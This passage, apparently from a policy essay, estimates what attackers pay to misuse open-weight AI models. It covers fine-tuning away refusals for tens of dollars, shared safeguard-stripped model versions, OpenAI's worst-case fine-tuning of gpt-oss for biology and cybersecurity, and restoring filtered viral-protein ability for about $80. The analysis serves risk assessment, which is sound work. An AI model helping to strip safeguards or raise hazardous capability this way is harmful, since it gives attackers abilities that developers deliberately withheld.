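The ranges are wide because each high estimate assumes that everything goes badly at once. Each case costs roughly 20 to 40 times as much as the one before it, and these differences are more informative than the exact totals. The totals exclude the costs of running the model afterwards and keeping the project secret, which depend more on the attacker's circumstances than on the training.

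A determined attacker may treat their own time as free, so the last row excludes it. In the second case, the specialist's time is free only if the attacker is the specialist or can find one who will help without pay.

AI agents reduce a different part of the cost, the technical work. If agents did all of that work in the second case, took as many hours as a person, and cost the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported, the total would fall to between $1,200 and $91,000. The organ builder's time accounts for $75,000 of the $91,000.

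Whether these sums would stop anyone depends on who is attacking. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Most groups behind such plots could afford the first case and many versions of the second, but not the third.

AI companies rarely state what budget they assume an attacker has. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many used labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them. An exception was Magic, whose policy described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. That budget would cover many versions of the third case.

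### Weakening a model's refusals

Developers train most released models to refuse harmful requests. Weakening those refusals gives the user access to abilities the model already has, without adding new ones. This costs much less than raising a model's ability, so the two need separate estimates.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues estimate in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that undoing safeguards by fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even for a model built to resist thousands of training steps. Ordinary safeguards fail much sooner. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper, describes the computing required as negligible and too little to count as a significant modification under any threshold.

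Many people don't even have to pay for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Once someone shares such a version, others can download it.

Removing a model's refusals cheaply doesn't have to damage the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while maintaining its scores on tests such as GPQA.

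The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that the effort an attacker needs varies between models and isn't always clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Ready-made versions with the safeguards already removed make skill less of a barrier.

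The headline figures are too high as estimates of an attacker's costs. Most of Alpaca's $600 was spent teaching LLaMA to follow instructions, which today's released models already do. An attacker doesn't need a stronger teacher model or a new method, so most of the costs the universities left out don't apply either.

### Raising ability: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most informative test of the harder project. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, to see what an attacker might achieve.

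"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. It also assumes that this attacker couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys about 365,000 H100-hours, or 17 per cent of what the original training run used. But the upper end of a seven-figure budget would pay for the whole run, so the two assumptions are consistent only if the budget is near the lower end or the attacker lacks the expertise to train such a model from scratch.

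The seven-figure sum is the imagined attacker's budget, and the paper doesn't say how much OpenAI spent on the tests. The model card lists cost estimates for attackers with few resources as future work. The study is therefore better evidence of what a lot of money and skill can achieve than of the minimum an attacker would need.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data. They then compared it with human experts on four tests.

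| Biology test | Expert level | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---:|---|
| Long answers to questions about biological risk | about 20% | above |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | below |

The model was good at answering written questions but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. Removing refusals is cheap, so much of the gain probably didn't depend on a million-dollar budget.

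The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. Overall, it did slightly better than other open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned those models, which probably made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was.

The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints.

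The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on this kind of multi-step work, which may be why more security training made so little difference. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts, but none added more than four percentage points.

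Another option was to try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. That many tries might be practical for someone working in private on a copy of a program. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts could alert the defenders, so an attacker who needs secrecy may be unable to use this method even if it takes little computing.

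### How far to trust the worst case

OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, so outside review mattered. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent points settled. In the sixth, it asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them, so outsiders can check the test scores more easily than the conclusion that the model was below the danger level.

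The review was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved the review before publication, and METR could recommend only changes that would take no more than 14 business days. METR wasn't asked whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of what the model could do. Their datasets were small and incomplete, partly because experts must carefully select good examples of advanced skills. They used fairly simple tools and didn't try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their results are therefore a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve, even though they called the work a worst-case study.

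According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported this kind of test before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating such tests as a necessary step.

The closest work from 2026 is on a much narrower kind of model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to three billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. This made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but left them about as good at others. Fine-tuning on viral sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 of H100 time for the largest models.

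Like the $20 for s1, the $80 covers only computing. It applies only to an attacker who already has the relevant data, and it excludes the work of finding a training method. The tests measured predictions about proteins, which are far from the ability to cause harm. But the result shows that leaving data out of training offers little protection when the same data is available elsewhere.

Base models have also improved since OpenAI's test. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so an attacker who waits can download a better model for free. The failures in the simulated networks came from weak general skills, which developers are working hard to improve for ordinary customers. A later release may have the skills that an attacker couldn't get by spending a million dollars on fine-tuning in 2025.

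### Are the headline figures too low or too high?

On one view, headlines such as "$50" make attacks look far cheaper than they are, because they give the price of a successful run and leave out the work of finding out how to make it succeed. Even the experienced team in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* used most of its post-training GPU-hours on development runs. OpenAI had specialist data and some of the best training software in the world, and still hardly improved gpt-oss at cybersecurity. Zhang therefore estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million to $10 million, but cites OpenAI's study for that range, so it isn't independent evidence.

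The headline costs could also make attacks look too expensive, because an attacker doesn't have to repeat the original research. Alpaca's training examples were free from the day it was announced, and modified models can spread just as quickly. AI agents can now do much of the technical work, and may eventually fill in what a publication leaves out. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test AISI built of whether agents can reconstruct biological AI tools from partial descriptions. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which could make withholding details less effective at preventing misuse.

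The headline figures are too high for an attacker who wants to weaken a model's refusals or repeat Alpaca. For repeating s1 or Sky-T1, they are about right for the computing but too low once the attacker's time is counted. They are too low by a factor of ten to several hundred for work in a new field, and by more than that for a new method.

The main uncertainty is how long a project stays expensive, because an attacker doesn't have to pay for the new method themselves. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for legitimate reasons and then releases the weights. The start-up might spend millions, but an attacker could then use the weights for free, and nobody can recall copies that have already been made. OpenAI's study treated this scenario as out of scope.

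Taori and colleagues argued in 2023 that once they had published Alpaca's recipe, releasing the data and code as well would add little risk, because the recipe was so simple. That was reasonable for Alpaca, whose examples cost less than $500. It would be a poor argument in a field where specialists had spent hundreds of hours checking the examples, because having to build such a dataset is what keeps an attacker's costs high. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle data is, and the answer probably differs a great deal between fields.

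### Why a $50 mathematics score is weak evidence about harm

The s1 result depended on unusually favourable conditions in mathematics. The team could download tens of thousands of problems with known answers, have a teacher model write out solutions and measure progress automatically. Few harmful tasks come with a public set of solved examples, and for many, an attacker couldn't find out whether the model's advice was right without trying it.

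Mathematics also benefits more than other subjects from copying a teacher's reasoning. Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same scores as training on R1's outputs. It would have taken several orders of magnitude more for competition mathematics, but only several times more for GPQA's science questions. The pattern also holds for s1, whose mathematics score roughly doubled while its science score rose by about ten percentage points.

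The clearest evidence comes from the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, which scored 95.8 per cent on AIME 2024 without tools, far above s1's 56.7. Even after further training, it couldn't complete an attack on a simulated network unaided, and it was worse than biologists at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Since a nearly perfect mathematics score didn't come with those abilities, s1's cheap improvement from 27 to 57 per cent is weak evidence of them.

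Some harmful abilities could still be cheap to bring out. If a base model already has one but rarely uses it, training on a small dataset could make its use routine, as seems to have happened with long mathematical reasoning in s1. Checking whether this applies to a particular ability requires testing it directly on the base model in question, with someone qualified to judge the answers.
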